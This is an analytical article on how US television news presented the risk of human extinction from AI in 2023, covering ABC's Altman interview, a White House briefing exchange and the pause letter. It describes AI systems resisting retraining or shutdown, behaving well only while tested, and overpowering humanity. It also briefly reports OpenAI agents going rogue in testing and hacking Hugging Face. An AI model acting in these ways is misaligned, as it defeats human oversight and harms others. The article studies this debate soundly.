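# How American network and cable news presented the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023

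## The extinction argument and American television news in early 2023

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Academics and AI researchers had argued about it for years, in technical papers and books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, before American television news took it up in spring 2023. Four items from that March and April were widely repeated. ABC News interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Peter Doocy of Fox News questioned the White House press secretary about AI at a briefing. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on Google, and Tucker Carlson interviewed Elon Musk on Fox News.

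Experts more often use the broader term "existential risk", which also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. People on television and in print shift between the two meanings, so a warning about losing control can become a warning about everyone dying, or the reverse, even though no one's view has changed.

### The argument in five steps

People who conclude that advanced AI could kill everyone mostly rely on a chain of reasoning in which every link has to hold.

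1. People can build AI systems more capable than themselves at the work that brings power, such as science, programming, persuasion and planning. In March 2023 the freshest evidence was the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-4*, a model that scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Sceptics saw hype in such claims: Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors described these "powerful digital minds" as imagined, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

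2. Present training does not reliably give such systems the goals their developers intend. Nobody writes a goal into a chatbot line by line. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people rank alternative answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and then adjusted the chatbot until it scored well with the second model. A system trained this way learns to produce what raters prefer, which can differ from what they want, and OpenAI itself listed plausible but wrong answers among ChatGPT's faults. The usual reply is that the methods keep improving: by OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was 82% less inclined than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

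3. A system with other goals would have reason to gain resources and resist correction. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, and a developer who retrains the system or switches it off puts an end to the pursuit. The step requires neither malice nor consciousness, though it does require a system that pursues goals consistently over long periods. One commenter in a LessWrong forum thread, *FLI open letter*, argued that developers can avoid the problem with systems that carry nothing over from one task to the next, and that these would be more reliable anyway.

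4. Such systems could succeed against human opposition. Software can run fast and in many copies, and another commenter in the same thread imagined a thousand copies thinking so quickly that people would seem to them as slow as rocks. The first commenter answered that shortages of computing power, accurate data, robots and money, along with the time it takes to find better algorithms, would spread any such rise over decades.

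5. Competing developers may build them anyway. A company that stops out of caution may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, and governments face the same problem with one another. Against this, a third commenter pointed out that very few organisations could carry out the largest training runs, which made a limit enforceable, at least in 2023.

The fullest written version of the argument from before 2023, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), is close to these five steps. It used six premises, set a deadline of 2070 and attached a rough probability to each premise. Multiplying them gave about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% the following year. The arithmetic explains much of the disagreement among people who accept the same chain of steps. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 33% overall, while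 someone who gives each step 50% gets about 3%.

Carlsmith's argument ends in the "full disempowerment" of humanity, which is an existential catastrophe but not necessarily extinction. Extinction requires the further claim that systems in control would kill people, either as obstacles or as a side effect of using the land, energy and materials that people live on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats disempowerment and catastrophe as separate claims. It separately covers "situational awareness", a system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This matters for the third step because a system with that knowledge could behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

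In an unusual response to the fifth step, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories evidently thought that competition was a real obstacle to slowing down and that governments could do something about it.

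### A short chronology

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 16 March: ABC News ran its interview with Altman.
- 29 March: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, made public an open letter asking for a pause in AI training.
- 30 March: Doocy put his question at the White House, quoting an essay in *TIME* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.
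- 16 April: CBS broadcast the *60 Minutes* report on Google.
- 17 and 18 April: Fox News broadcast Carlson's interview with Musk in two parts.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction.

News coverage suggests that the pause letter was released on 29 March, though many accounts give 22 March, the date printed on it. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), in *TIME*, is stamped 04:01 UTC on 29 March, one minute past midnight in New York. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the letter's text to a discussion forum three minutes later, in *FLI open letter*. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) followed in *Fortune* at 6:34 that morning, Eastern time. The timing suggests an embargo that lifted at midnight. It also means that the letter had been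 public for about a day when Doocy asked about it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. Two days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the request left most AI work alone, since research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

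The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its best-known passage is a series of questions about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation. The letter contains parts of the extinction argument: AI systems are becoming competitive with people, their makers cannot reliably control them, and the laboratories are in a race. It gives no reasoning for the third and fourth steps, which explain why a capable system would act against people and how it could win. Carlsmith's report and Bostrom's book appear only in the notes. A supporter of slowing down complained in the LessWrong thread that the letter gave no argument for why future systems would be dangerous. In the organisers' *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, Akhil (2023) summarised the key message as society's need for time to adapt. A television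 producer who had only the letter therefore had an alarming conclusion and some famous names, but only about half of the argument.

The letter's organisers at first accepted signatures without checking them, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who had not signed, briefly appeared on the list. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first morning. By 31 March there were more than 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which reported that four experts were unhappy that the letter cited their work.

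Other critics responded just as quickly, with differing objections. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and said only governments could enforce it. Bender wrote on Twitter that the real harms lay in concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information ecosystem, and had never come from AI that was too powerful. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a blog post quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were serious concerns but thought the letter replaced present harms with speculative ones. Ng objected to the remedy, while the others objected mainly to the choice of problem, and someone could accept all five steps and still share their worry about neglected harms. From the end of March, a producer who wanted a critic could find several on record.

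The statement of 30 May was far more direct. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders of Meta did not sign. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers described the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks and their hope of opening up discussion. They kept the statement short on purpose, so it contained none of the five steps.

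ABC's Good Morning America covered the joint statement on extinction from the heads of the leading laboratories the day after its release, in *AI experts warn technology poses ‘risk of extinction’* (2023), and reported at least 350 signatories. All four of the spring broadcasts had already aired, so it would be unfair to fault their producers for leaving the statement out.

### Four television formats

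The kind of programme greatly affects how much of a five-step argument can reach a viewer. The running times below are approximate norms, and producers depart from them when a story seems to deserve it.

Evening news programs on the American broadcast networks run for half an hour, including about seven or eight minutes of advertisements. Most reports are packages, which are pre-recorded, edited items in which a correspondent's narration links short interview clips called sound bites. The correspondent and a producer choose whom to interview, senior producers approve the script, and a video editor assembles the pictures. A package usually lasts between one and a half and three minutes. An interviewee may talk for an hour, have only two sentences broadcast, and have no say in which two are chosen.

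A newsmagazine such as *60 Minutes* has more time for each subject. A typical edition has three reports of about twelve or thirteen minutes each, and sometimes two of them cover the same subject. Producers work on a single report for weeks or months and propose the interviewees. The executive producer watches drafts and orders cuts. When the subject is a company's laboratories, the company also influences who is interviewed, since it decides whether to let the cameras in and which employees to make available.

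On a prime-time cable programme, booking staff approach guests, but the host's interests largely determine who is invited and what they discuss. An ordinary interview lasts perhaps four to eight minutes and is often live and therefore uncut. The host may record a much longer conversation with a star guest, which the programme's staff then edit and can spread over more than one night, as Carlson's did with Musk. Neither the host nor the staff have to invite a second guest who disagrees.

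In a briefing-room exchange, a spokesperson for the president with no particular expertise in the subject answers the questions, rather than an invited guest. A news organisation assigns a reporter to the White House, and the press secretary decides whom to call on and when to move on. The whole briefing airs live and unedited. An exchange between one reporter and the press secretary tends to last a minute or two, and any newsroom can later cut it to the liveliest few seconds. Fox News made Doocy's questions into a video clip and an article, and many more people probably saw some version of the clip than watched the briefing.

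### What kinds of evidence exist

Transcripts are the best record of what a programme put on air, but they omit pictures and tone of voice, and they reveal cuts only if the network also published a longer version of the interview. Headlines added later to online videos are not part of the broadcast. Counts of mentions cover far more material. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, researchers searched an archive of television news and found that stations began running chatbot stories almost daily in early 2023, with the business channel CNBC well ahead and CNN and Fox News ahead of MSNBC. But a tally of ChatGPT mentions cannot show how many stories dealt with extinction or whether a host took the idea seriously. That requires content analysis, in which people read or watch each item and code it by fixed rules. Experiments that randomly assign people to different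 clips or articles provide the strongest evidence that coverage changes minds, although most measure the effect of a single exposure soon afterwards. Polls record what the public believed at the time. A Fox News poll in April 2023 found about half of voters unfamiliar with programs like ChatGPT, and the Center for AI Safety cited another in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Neither figure shows how much television influenced the answers.

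## ABC's interview with Sam Altman, March 2023

Rebecca Jarvis, chief business, technology and economics correspondent of ABC News, interviewed Sam Altman on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. She also spoke to Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer. Most people who remember the interview remember Altman's phrase "a little bit scared", which he used to assure viewers that OpenAI was careful. He talked about catastrophe in other parts of the interview, which Fox News and others left out.

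### Which version ran where

ABC published a written account of the interview on 16 March, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), with a notice that the interview would air on *World News Tonight with David Muir* at 6:30 that evening. It aired that day, according to TheBlaze's *CEO behind ChatGPT admits he's 'a little bit scared' of powerful AI*.

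The next day ABC posted three edited versions online. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) lasts 4:36, Good Morning America's *Inside the mind behind ChatGPT* (2023) lasts 8:29, and Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023) lasts 21:21. ABC does not name a programme on any of the three pages, so matching the versions to broadcasts requires some inference.

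ABC probably made the 21-minute version for the web. A machine-written summary of it, Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society*, ends with an appeal to subscribe to the network's YouTube channel. The version cannot have run on *World News Tonight*, which has a half-hour slot for all of the day's news and advertisements in the schedule that ABC (2023) sent to its stations. It cannot have run on the newsmagazine *20/20* either, because ABC devoted that programme's 17 March edition to a murder in North Dakota.

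Even 4:36 would be long for an evening news package. *World News Tonight* may have given its exclusive extra time, or it may have run a version shorter than any ABC later posted. The 8:29 version may have run on *Nightline*, ABC's late-night programme, but that is a guess based on its length.

There seems to be no public transcript of the two shorter versions, so they can't be compared with the long one question by question. Brigham Young University (BYU) has a machine transcript of the long version, *AI Transcript (WEBVTT)*, on its website. Its time codes stop at 21:22, a second past the length of ABC's video, and its topics come in the same order as in Video Highlight's summary. It does not label the speakers, but the context and ABC's article usually make clear who is talking.

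The long version also omits parts of the interview. Its transcript lacks Altman's description of the system as "a tool that is very much in human control", which ABC's article quotes. It also lacks a remark beginning "The reason to develop AI at all", which TheBlaze and *Tech guru behind ChatGPT 'a little bit scared' of his creation* (Clark, 2023) both quote, presumably from the broadcast or one of the shorter videos. If so, at least one shorter version included material that the long one left out.

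### What Altman and Murati said about catastrophe

Less than two minutes into the long version, Jarvis asked Altman for the worst possible outcome. He said there was "a set of very bad outcomes" and named two that particularly worried him, large-scale disinformation and offensive cyberattacks. Jarvis asked how confident he was that what he had built would not lead to them. He said, "We'll adapt it," and agreed when she asked whether he meant adapting it as negative things occurred.

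OpenAI argued for releasing its products early, while the stakes were low, so that it could apply what it learned from mistakes to later systems. Altman thought it far riskier to build a "GPT-7" in secret and release it all at once. This approach works only if people can notice the mistakes and survive them. People who accept the extinction argument expect both conditions to fail eventually, because a system that resists correction might behave well until it no longer had to. Jarvis' follow-up came close to this objection, but she did not press it.

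She raised the loss of control four more times. She asked whether there was a "point of no return" as machines took on more human abilities. It was apparently Murati who answered that there could be, but that nobody could yet tell what it would look like. She then asked Altman whether there was a kill switch. He said yes, and explained that any engineer could disable the model or replace it with another version. She asked whether the model could become more powerful than that engineer. He answered that it could in science fiction films, but that the real model sat on a server and waited for someone to give it an input.

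The most direct exchange came about fifteen minutes in. Jarvis had listed lost jobs, racial bias, misinformation and machines smarter than all of humanity combined, and asked Altman why he had created the technology. He asked in return whether she would push a button to stop it if that meant giving up cures for every disease. Jarvis asked whether he would push the button if there were a 5% chance that AI would be "the end of the world". Altman said he would push a button to slow it down, and that people would need to find ways to slow the technology over time. He neither accepted nor disputed the 5%. Two weeks later, the pause letter asked for a much more specific slowdown.

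Near the end of the interview, Jarvis asked whether OpenAI could prevent its systems from growing more powerful than people, communicating with each other and planning "our destruction". Altman warned her against treating ChatGPT as a person. He said it predicted the next word and could not form plans of its own. When Jarvis pressed him on this, he said he could imagine AI systems other than large language models forming their own plans "in the far future".

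These four exchanges take up about two and a quarter minutes by the transcript's time codes, a little over a tenth of the long version. Jarvis started all four. Neither she nor her guests used the word "extinction".

ABC's article is the best available guide to what the network thought worth keeping from the interview when it had less room.

| Subject | Long version | ABC's article of 16 March |
|---|---|---|
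| Worst outcomes | Disinformation and cyberattacks | The same |
| Rivals | Other developers will leave out OpenAI's safety limits | The same |
| Jobs | Altman worries most about large shifts within a few years | The same |
| Shutting systems down | Any engineer can disable the model | Nothing |
| A 5% chance of the end of the world | Altman would slow AI down | Nothing |
| AI planning against people | ChatGPT cannot; other designs might in the far future | A "common sci-fi fear that Altman doesn't share" |
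| Regulation | Governments and international institutions write a governing document for AI developers | A general call to involve regulators and society |

ABC kept nearly all the dangers that come from people misusing AI or adopting it too fast, but dropped most of what Altman said about AI that people might fail to control. For example, Jarvis quoted Vladimir Putin's prediction that the winner of the AI race would control humankind. Altman called it chilling and said he hoped instead for systems that would become "an amplifier of human will, but not this autonomous system". In the article, the quotation ends after "human will". In the long version, Altman also replied "Really don't want that" when Jarvis went on to describe a single controller, "essentially God".

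The article contains part of the extinction argument. It explained that OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, which is close to the argument's first step. Altman's worry about less careful rivals is close to the fifth step, but he meant rivals whose products would help people do harm. A reader would have no reason to connect that worry with a system that pursued its own goals, and the article included only Altman's reassurance about such systems.

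The reassurance fairly described ChatGPT as the public knew it in March 2023. One could infer little from it about later systems, as Altman acknowledged in answer to Jarvis's two-word follow-up. Omitting his answer made the reassurance seem to apply to AI in general.

### "A little bit scared"

Jarvis commented that AI involved a huge number of unknowns, some of which "could turn out very badly for society". Altman replied that OpenAI had to be cautious, but also had to release its products and make its mistakes early. He then made the famous remark that people "should be happy that we're a little bit scared of this".

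Altman presented fear of AI as a reason to trust OpenAI. Jarvis asked whether he was scared himself, and he said, "A little bit, yeah, of course." When she asked again, he replied that if he said he were not, people should either not trust him or be very unhappy that he had the job.

It was therefore accurate to report that Altman was a little bit scared, because he said so when asked directly. But coverage left out his reason for bringing it up, which was that OpenAI's fear should make people feel better. ABC was the first to omit it. The headline on its article shortened the sentence to "A little bit scared of this". A day later, on 17 March, the network posted Good Morning America's *After Chat GPT CEO says he's ‘a little scared’ of AI* (2023), a nine-minute discussion with Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University. The title continues with the question "should you be?"

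Other outlets made Altman's fear sound more like a confession. Clark's article for Fox News said he "admitted" to being scared of his company's creation, and the headline paired the fear with his remark that AI would eliminate many current jobs. TheBlaze, a conservative news site, used "admits" and the same remark about jobs. Both articles quoted his answer about trust further down, so readers who got that far could work out roughly what he had meant.

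CNBC reported, in a story that Newsio (2023) reproduced, that Altman was a "little bit scared" of AI and of how it could affect the workforce, elections and the spread of disinformation. The interview covered these subjects, but Altman did not list them when he used the phrase. He brought up disinformation about twenty seconds later, in answer to a different question. Jobs came up after more than ten minutes and elections after fifteen, both times because Jarvis asked. It is unclear what Altman meant by "this", and Jarvis' comment about unknowns is compatible with almost any reading.

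None of these outlets connected the phrase with human extinction. The headlines made Altman sound more frightened than he had on camera, but the fear they described was mostly about work and misinformation. The outlets could have chosen a different line. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers ... won’t put on safety limits*, focused a *Fortune* story on less careful competitors and the limited time that society had to respond. Altman had volunteered that warning, and it was more relevant to the argument about extinction than his state of mind was.

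### What Altman said about extinction elsewhere

Altman had been much blunter in January, when he said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman ... says the A.I. future is both awesome and terrifying*. Shin (2023), in a *Fortune* collection of Altman's warnings, noted that he had made the remark to StrictlyVC, a newsletter for the venture capital industry. Shin also recalled an older line, at least partly a joke, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

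Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. ABC's Good Morning America clip of the hearing, *OpenAI CEO fears ‘significant harm to the world’* (2023), is 34 seconds long. In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman introduced OpenAI by citing the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI. Two weeks later, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

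Within five months, Altman had told investors that the worst case was the end for everyone, described very bad outcomes to a television audience as disinformation and cyberattacks, and signed a public warning about extinction. He may simply have been answering the questions he was asked. Jarvis had come to talk about GPT-4, and she often asked about "what you've built" or about ChatGPT by name. Altman could believe that some future AI might kill everyone and also believe, correctly, that the chatbot released the day before would not. The 5% exchange supports this reading, because when Jarvis did ask about the end of the world, Altman did not dismiss the question and told her that AI would have to slow down. He also said that he and Elon Musk agreed on how important it was "to the future of humanity" to get the technology right.

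The other possibility is that Altman softened his message for a mass audience in the week of a product launch. The best evidence is his answer when asked about the worst possible outcome. The question was not limited to ChatGPT, and it was very close to the one he had answered with "lights-out" in January. This time he moved quickly from the worst outcome to the ones that particularly worried him, disinformation and cyberattacks, which are serious but which a company can promise to manage.

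Altman's later interviews fit either account. In The New Yorker's *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, he told David Remnick that people who believed none of "the sci-fi stories" could still be "freaked out" by the speed and scale of the change. *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* (Fore, 2025) reports that he again worried about the "rate of change" on *The Tonight Show* in December 2025. Speed may be what troubles him most, as he told Jarvis, but it is also an easier subject for general audiences than everyone dying. On balance, the focus on GPT-4 explains most of his answers to ABC, but it does not explain well why he left out the worst case when Jarvis asked for it.

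ABC left Altman's comments on slowing down and on future systems out of its article. Comparing the January remark with the article alone therefore makes the change in his message look bigger than it was in the interview.

His reassurances also turned out to cover less than viewers might have supposed. When he said "Yes" about a kill switch, he was referring to OpenAI's own product, which its engineers could turn off. In a later conversation with *The Economist*, posted as *Sam Altman: there's no "magic red button" to stop AI*, he was talking about the technology as a whole. In September 2025, he still told Tucker Carlson that AI systems "don't do anything unless you ask", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). A year later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman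 spoke of "sailing in unknown waters" and expected companies like his to slow their releases until their controls caught up.

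## The White House briefing question about everyone dying

On 30 March 2023, two weeks after ABC aired its interview with Altman, Peter Doocy of Fox News told President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert expected everyone on Earth to die. People in the briefing room laughed. The exchange on AI lasted two and a half minutes and aired live and unedited.

### Two and a half minutes

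The White House published a transcript of the briefing, and Roll Call's *Press Briefing* (2023), from the transcript service Factbase, adds the time of each remark. Jean-Pierre took questions that afternoon on Russia's arrest of the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Evan Gershkovich, a school shooting in Nashville and recent bank failures. Just before she called on Doocy, a reporter introduced a subject as "not a life-or-death question" and asked whether Biden would go to a baseball game that season.

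Doocy began at 42:58 by citing the pause letter. He said a thousand of "the world's smartest people" saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and he asked whether it would. In a 48-second answer, Jean-Pierre said the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed many of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

At 44:00 Doocy cited an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He said the expert had stated that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The question took 21 seconds, including the laughter. Jean-Pierre laughed too and called his delivery "quite something". Doocy replied, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that there was a process, that the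 blueprint had come out in October and that officials had seen the letter.

At 44:45 Doocy asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and that Doocy had laid out the risks "in a very dramatic way". Doocy asked if anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. She agreed that it was "pretty dramatic", to more laughter, and thanked him "for the drama". By 45:29 she had called on someone else.

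AI took up 151 of the briefing's 3,381 seconds, or about 4.5%, and the part that began with the extinction question lasted 89 seconds. Jean-Pierre spoke for about 54 of them, which would have been enough time to address the claim.

The next reporter went back to Gershkovich, a fellow journalist whom Russia had just arrested, and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic". Doocy's topic had been the death of everyone, but no one in the room had treated it as serious for the past minute and a half.

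### The essay behind the quotation

The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay had appeared in TIME the day before. He had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

Yudkowsky's argument covers most of the five steps. He was concerned with AI smarter than people, and thought a laboratory could cross the critical threshold without noticing. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that it would not have to hate them to kill them, because they consist of atoms it could use for something else. This reasoning connects losing control to extinction, a link Carlsmith's report left open. He compared humanity facing such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. He also argued that an AI with only an internet connection could start building things in the physical world, because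 some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them. He addressed competition by saying that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them.

He also rejected the idea of learning from early mistakes, which Altman had defended on ABC, because he thought the first serious mistake with an AI smarter than people would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He thought making such systems safe could easily take 30 years.

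Yudkowsky gave the third step the least attention. He referred to systems that "optimize hard" but hardly explained why an AI would pursue a goal so single-mindedly. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, one commenter described sending it to four friends who did not work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, and another thought the essay was overwrought and its argument was missing some links. Both still favoured more caution, the first because so many experts seemed worried.

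Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, governments should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. On 31 March he added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first, only that a threat of nuclear retaliation should not stop an airstrike.

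The forum's commenters argued mostly about this part. Some defenders pointed to Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. A critic replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Another critic, who put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan insane at those odds but conceded that it made sense for someone who put the chance above 99%, as he thought Yudkowsky did. So people who agree on the steps of the argument can still disagree about the airstrikes if they differ on how likely each step is.

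### What Doocy's paraphrase changed

Yudkowsky wrote that he and many other researchers thought an AI of superhuman intelligence would most likely kill everyone if anyone created it "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Doocy quoted six words of that sentence and paraphrased the rest.

Doocy's biggest omission was that Yudkowsky was warning about superhumanly smart AI. Viewers who knew of AI only from ChatGPT could easily have thought that he expected ChatGPT to kill everyone, which does sound crazy. Doocy also changed the condition for survival. Yudkowsky thought that people could in principle build a superhumanly smart AI and survive, given enough preparation and new science, and he wanted a moratorium on large training runs because neither existed yet. In Doocy's version, everyone dies unless there is a pause on "AI development", which is a much broader category.

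Still, Doocy's question summarized the essay's conclusion tolerably well. Yudkowsky did write that everyone would die if "we go ahead on this", and he stressed that he did not mean a remote chance. If anything, Doocy understated the claim by citing one expert, when the essay had attributed the view to many researchers. He gave the expert's institute but not his name, so a viewer would have had to search for the quotation to find the essay.

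He gave none of the reasons either. Even one would have helped, such as that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine care whether people live. Saying so would have taken about five seconds and given Jean-Pierre something to answer besides the tone.

Doocy's question about self-awareness moved further from the argument, because Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on whether AI systems were conscious. Doocy may have got the idea from an aside in the essay, but Yudkowsky raised self-awareness there mainly as a moral problem, since people might create conscious minds and then own them, and as a sign of how little anyone understood these systems. Jean-Pierre could have truthfully said that Biden was not worried about self-aware machines without revealing whether he was worried about extinction.

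### What Jean-Pierre answered

Jean-Pierre mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times and the blueprint three times. This was a reasonable answer to Doocy's first question, which was about regulation. The White House had published the blueprint in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* listed the blueprint's five principles, which cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the right to a human alternative. They suit a bank or an employer that uses software to make decisions about people. The principle on safe and effective systems comes closest to Yudkowsky's subject, but it offers little help to a government worried about an AI that resists its developers.

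She gave much the same answer to the extinction question, saying "We have seen the letter," although Doocy was now asking about an essay by someone who had declined to sign it. She did not say whether anyone in the administration had read the essay, or whether officials thought the claim was true, false or worth looking into.

The press secretary did not offer to look into the AI question, as she usually did when she could not answer one. Later in the same briefing, she said she would have to check with her team about a Tesla factory and Russian grain, and offered to check on a reported phone call with Vietnam's Communist Party leader. It would be unreasonable to expect her to state the government's view on human extinction on live television in response to a day-old essay. But when Fox News contacted her afterwards, she referred the outlet to the National Security Council, which had sent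 no comment more than 24 hours later.

The press secretary's remarks about Doocy's delivery did more to end the discussion than her comments about process. Once they were talking about how dramatic he sounded, any further question came across as more drama. Doocy made his best point of the afternoon when he replied that everyone dying is dramatic however one says it, but the Reply got a laugh and she moved on.

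### How three outlets packaged the clip

Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy, and the rest of its headline referred to the slaughter of all life in a "robot apocalypse". *The Independent*'s *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means ...* (Asher, 2023) also led with the laughter but added some background on the pause letter and the institute. Fox News took a political angle, reporting that the White House was "largely on the sidelines" while lawmakers of both parties took up AI.

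| | Fox News | Mediaite | Asher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the briefing | Thursday | Friday | Friday |
| Source of the quotation | Yudkowsky, by name | An expert at the institute | An expert at the institute |
| Yudkowsky's condition | Quoted in full | Missing | Missing |
| Doocy's "more dramatic" reply | Missing | Included | Missing |
| Further comment from officials | Sought, none received | None | None |

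The briefing was on Thursday, not Friday. The mistake is harmless, and it may have happened because Jean-Pierre ended the briefing by wishing everyone a great weekend.

Some of Asher's other slips matter more. He put quotation marks around Doocy's words about an indefinite pause, which turned the reporter's paraphrase into the expert's own statement. He also reported Jean-Pierre as saying that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", although the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, as he explained a few paragraphs later. She had invited the confusion by answering a question about one document with a remark about another. He also quoted her as saying that a "comprehensive blueprint" was in place, but according to the White House transcript, she called the process comprehensive.

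Mediaite's opening sentence describes "self-aware machines" ending life on Earth. Doocy had asked about self-awareness separately, after the extinction question. Mediaite combined the two into a scenario that Yudkowsky had expressly said was not his.

Of the three articles, Fox News's served readers best on this point, because it alone told them both who had made the claim and what kind of AI he had in mind. It quoted Yudkowsky's sentence with the condition intact, along with his insistence that he did not mean a remote chance. It left out his reasons and his remarks about airstrikes, and the two senators it quoted talked about ethics, privacy and future hearings.

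### On the record, or laughed off

People who worried about extinction had mixed reactions to the clip. A forum commenter was surprised that the essay had reached a White House briefing at all. Yudkowsky had been making his case for about twenty years, and a reporter had put its conclusion to the president's spokeswoman, in words that remain in an official archive. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" is also a better question than it looks, because Doocy acknowledged the listener's first reaction and then asked whether it was right.

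The same commenter compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire in which astronomers cannot get politicians or television hosts to take their warnings about a comet seriously. The comparison is slightly unfair to Jean-Pierre, because Doocy set up the joke. Nobody can disagree that everyone dying "does not sound good", so he was not asking for information, and he delivered the question deadpan. It is also unclear whether people were laughing at the claim. The official transcript places the first laughter after his punchline, while Mediaite's version has some after "die".

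On the whole, the exchange did more to help people avoid the question than to raise it. It put the claim on the record but not the American government's position, and no other reporter in the room took the claim up. Most of what the clip achieved came afterwards, when Fox News printed the full sentence and tried to get an answer from the National Security Council. Doocy could have learned more by asking a less dramatic question, such as whether anyone in the government had assessed the risk.

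### The same question in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not do the same.

Reporters asked President Trump directly about extinction in September 2026, when they had much stronger material to draw on than Doocy had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning.

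On 10 September, as Trump left Dallas, reporters asked if he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported his answer alongside calls for limits that week from members of Congress and the European Commission.

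Trump's reply was clearer than Jean-Pierre's, and nobody had to joke to get it. But he gave no reason to think the warnings were wrong. Being a year ahead of China is reassuring only if the winner can control what it builds, which Coxon and Yudkowsky doubted.

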